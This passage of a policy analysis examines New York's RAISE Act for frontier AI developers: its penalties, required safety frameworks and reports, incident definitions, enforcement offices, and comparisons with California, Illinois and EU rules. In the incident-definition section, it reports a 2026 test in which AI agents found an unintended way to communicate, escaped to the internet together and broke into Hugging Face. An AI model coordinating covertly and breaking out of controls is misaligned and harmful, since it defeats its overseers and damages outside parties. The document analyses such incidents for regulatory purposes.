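For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that could owe the penalty, this is 0.073 percent of a year's revenue. The federal maximum for failing to report PFAS is nearly 50 times as much per day. A developer that didn't register would also owe the assessments it hadn't paid, so failing to register wouldn't save it money if DIGIT found it.

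Other violations are more expensive.

| Violation by a large frontier developer | Penalty | Who pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid assessments | DIGIT, after a hearing |
| False information left uncorrected in the statement | $1,000 a day | DIGIT, after a hearing |
| Missing or inadequate safety framework or model report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general, in court |
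| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Same | Attorney general, in court |
| Unreported safety incident | Same | Attorney general, in court |
| Breach of the developer's own safety framework | Same | Attorney general, in court |

A developer that never registers might face both the daily penalty and the act's larger fines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations that carry the larger fines. The act's wording supports this reading, since those fines apply to any document that a developer must "transmit", and the daily penalty is added to other liability. Even with both penalties, the maximum for a first violation lasting a year would be $1.365 million, less than 0.3 percent of the smallest registrant's revenue.

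The act sets a daily penalty for failing to correct false information but doesn't specify when the penalty begins to accrue. If it accrues only after an official notices the error, a developer could deliberately leave out a shareholder, wait to be asked, and correct the statement the same day without owing anything. If it accrues from the day of filing, the developer would owe the penalty for every day until it corrected the statement.

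Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model and notify the state of safety incidents, whatever the developer's revenue. But the section on fines applies only to large frontier developers, so the act contains no specific penalty for a company with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident.

The size of the penalties is unlikely to worry the best-known developers, which will probably register because failing to file a simple form would hurt their reputations. The penalties matter more for a company that wants to avoid attention.

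### Reports on the developer's own website

Most of what the public will learn about the models will come from outside the register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that contains the amended text, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

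The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable, but a company with a vague framework has fewer specific promises to keep.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. The report must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Developers can instead include this information in a longer document, such as the "system cards" that several already publish with new models.

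A substantially modified model needs a new report too, but each developer decides whether a modification is substantial, using the method set out in its own framework. Two companies could therefore make the same change and reach different conclusions while both following the law. The report doesn't have to include the computing power used, the number of parameters or anything about the training data, all of which were in the 2024 design for a national registry.

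Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. EPA similarly requires substantiation for secrecy claims, but under New York's act the reasons are reviewed only if DIGIT chooses to examine a particular redaction, and the act sets no deadline or quota for doing so.

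### How much developers disclose now

Two academic projects compile what developers disclose without a registry, and both show large gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how a developer builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A developer earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

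The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which introduced new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

New York's transparency report requires almost none of that. A developer could comply fully and hardly raise its score, because the compulsory fields, such as languages and release date, are mostly things a company tells its customers anyway. The required summaries of risk assessments are the main exception. A high score also doesn't mean the information is correct, because the researchers gave credit for disclosure and, like the staff who check European chemical files for completeness, mostly couldn't test the contents.

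*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), records 45 kinds of information from public sources about each of 30 prominent agents. The researchers invited the developers to comment and correct mistakes, and didn't give the agents an overall score. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23.

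Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures don't show how many agents are untested. Many of the agents run on other companies' models, and those companies may have published tests of the model alone. New York's act wouldn't add much information about agent testing, because it requires reports on frontier models and most companies that build agents on them aren't frontier developers.

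### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but DIGIT is only required to review developers' reports.

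The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much room this leaves. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

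If the act had been in force, OpenAI might have had to report this incident, but it could have argued otherwise. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than provoke deception, which favors reporting. But apparently nobody was hurt, and the company could have said that the agents exploited a gap in its controls without deceiving anyone. The act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and a research model might stay entirely in a California laboratory. A law on incident reporting should clearly cover an incident that alarmed much of the industry.

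Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could be the most valuable filings in the system, since companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. DWT suggests that companies consider negotiating for fewer summaries.

Neither the incident reports nor the internal risk summaries are open to public records requests. From January 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymized totals. Because there are perhaps ten large developers, it may have to leave out most of the detail to keep readers from identifying the companies involved. Secrecy probably makes developers more candid, and a report filed within 72 hours will often contain unconfirmed facts. But the state could release many of those facts a year later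 without much harm, and the act has no equivalent of the ten-year limit on secrecy claims for chemicals in the US.

### The offices that will run it

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That gave developers about seven weeks to register, which should be enough because the form mostly requires names and addresses.

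In September Hochul announced the new office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is the deputy director responsible for the act. Department of Financial Services staff experienced in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on it, and the state promised more full-time hires in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

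A small staff may be enough, since ten registrants would send about 40 internal risk summaries a year and officials could read every one. But officials would find it hard to question a company's summary of how it tested its own model without comparable technical knowledge, and people with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies that file.

The attorney general, Letitia James, will bring the larger cases. On November 17 she announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. The unit was still hiring. It will also help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children and on fake intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Those laws are likely to produce many more complaints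 than the RAISE Act.

James's office also has a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. Employees may be the best source of evidence that a company has ignored its own framework, because almost nobody outside the company could tell.

### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same thresholds as New York's, and much of the wording on frameworks and transparency reports is identical, so a developer can largely publish one set of documents for both states. But SB 53 doesn't set up a register of developers, and it gives them 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. DWT notes that the responsible agency in California has no broad power to write rules. California would therefore probably need new legislation to add a field to its forms, while New York can add one when needed.

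The third law is Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. California may follow Illinois, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up work on a system for independently auditing the safety of AI models.

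Unlike a filing, an audit can test a company's claims about itself, but only if the auditor has enough time and access. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had only limited information and a few days. The RAISE Act 2.0 would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would also require quarterly reports on how much of a developer's AI research is automated, and let DIGIT restrict the computing power that developers use for training. The power to restrict computing would make the reporting system much more like a licensing system, and legislators will presumably fight over it.

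The present approach has some support from people who are usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The EU's list of models

The EU registers the most powerful general-purpose models themselves, separately from its database of high-risk systems. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk" or the provider learns that it will. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the duty can apply before training has finished.

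The provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. Unlike a company that exempts its own hiring tool from the high-risk rules, it has to persuade the Commission, which can reject the argument. The Commission can also put a model in the category on its own initiative, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It must publish and update a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

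| | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials list | Large developers | Nothing | Models with systemic risk |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for registration | $500 million for the stricter duties | None |
| Maximum fine | $1,000 a day for not filing; $1 million, then $3 million, for other violations | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

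The EU's approach is better in most respects. Its list can show that a company has a new model, its threshold covers models a tenth of the size, and start-ups with no revenue aren't exempt. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, which is enough to concern its board. But neither this list nor the database of high-risk systems links a model to the products built on it.

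### Sharing reports between states

DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan proposes that New York share these documents with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would suit DIGIT because it is part of a financial regulator, and it wouldn't require a new law.

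California would gain the most from sharing, because a developer could report an incident to New York after three days and wait another 12 before telling California, where many of the laboratories are. Sharing would also let officials compare what a company had told each state. A similar comparison revealed Boeing's conflicting chromium figures.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing reports with other states. Under the act, a report that DIGIT passes on is exempt from New York's public records law, but another state's law would presumably govern the copy that state receives. A developer that feared disclosure there might put less in its reports. New York could reduce this risk by sharing only with states that offer the same protection.

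### The threat of federal pre-emption

The federal government may also challenge New York's act. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the original version, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order created a task force to challenge such laws in court. As JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, the order doesn't override state law by itself, and a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. StateScoop overstates the order's legal effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

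The administration argues that conflicting state laws slow down American companies, and that the strictest states shouldn't set policy for the whole country. Those states may be doing so in practice. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the de facto rules while Congress struggled to agree on national ones. However, New York rewrote its act largely to match California's, which weakens the argument about conflict. The clearest remaining difference is the deadline for incident reports, and a company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one.

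Congress could override state AI laws through the Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in November 2026. The act would also authorize $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June, a group of state legislators urged Congress to reject it. James had earlier joined attorneys general of both parties in opposing federal limits on state AI laws.

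The RAISE Act already allows a milder form of federal involvement. If a federal rule on incident reports is at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT can let developers follow the federal rule instead, provided they send New York a copy of each report.

The register imposes almost no burden, but its wording may invite a federal challenge. DWT notes that the administration wants to override state laws that regulate "AI development", and section 1428 forbids companies from developing a frontier model in New York without a current filing. If a court struck down only that section, developers would still have to publish their frameworks and report incidents, but the state would lose its list of developers and the assessments that fund oversight.
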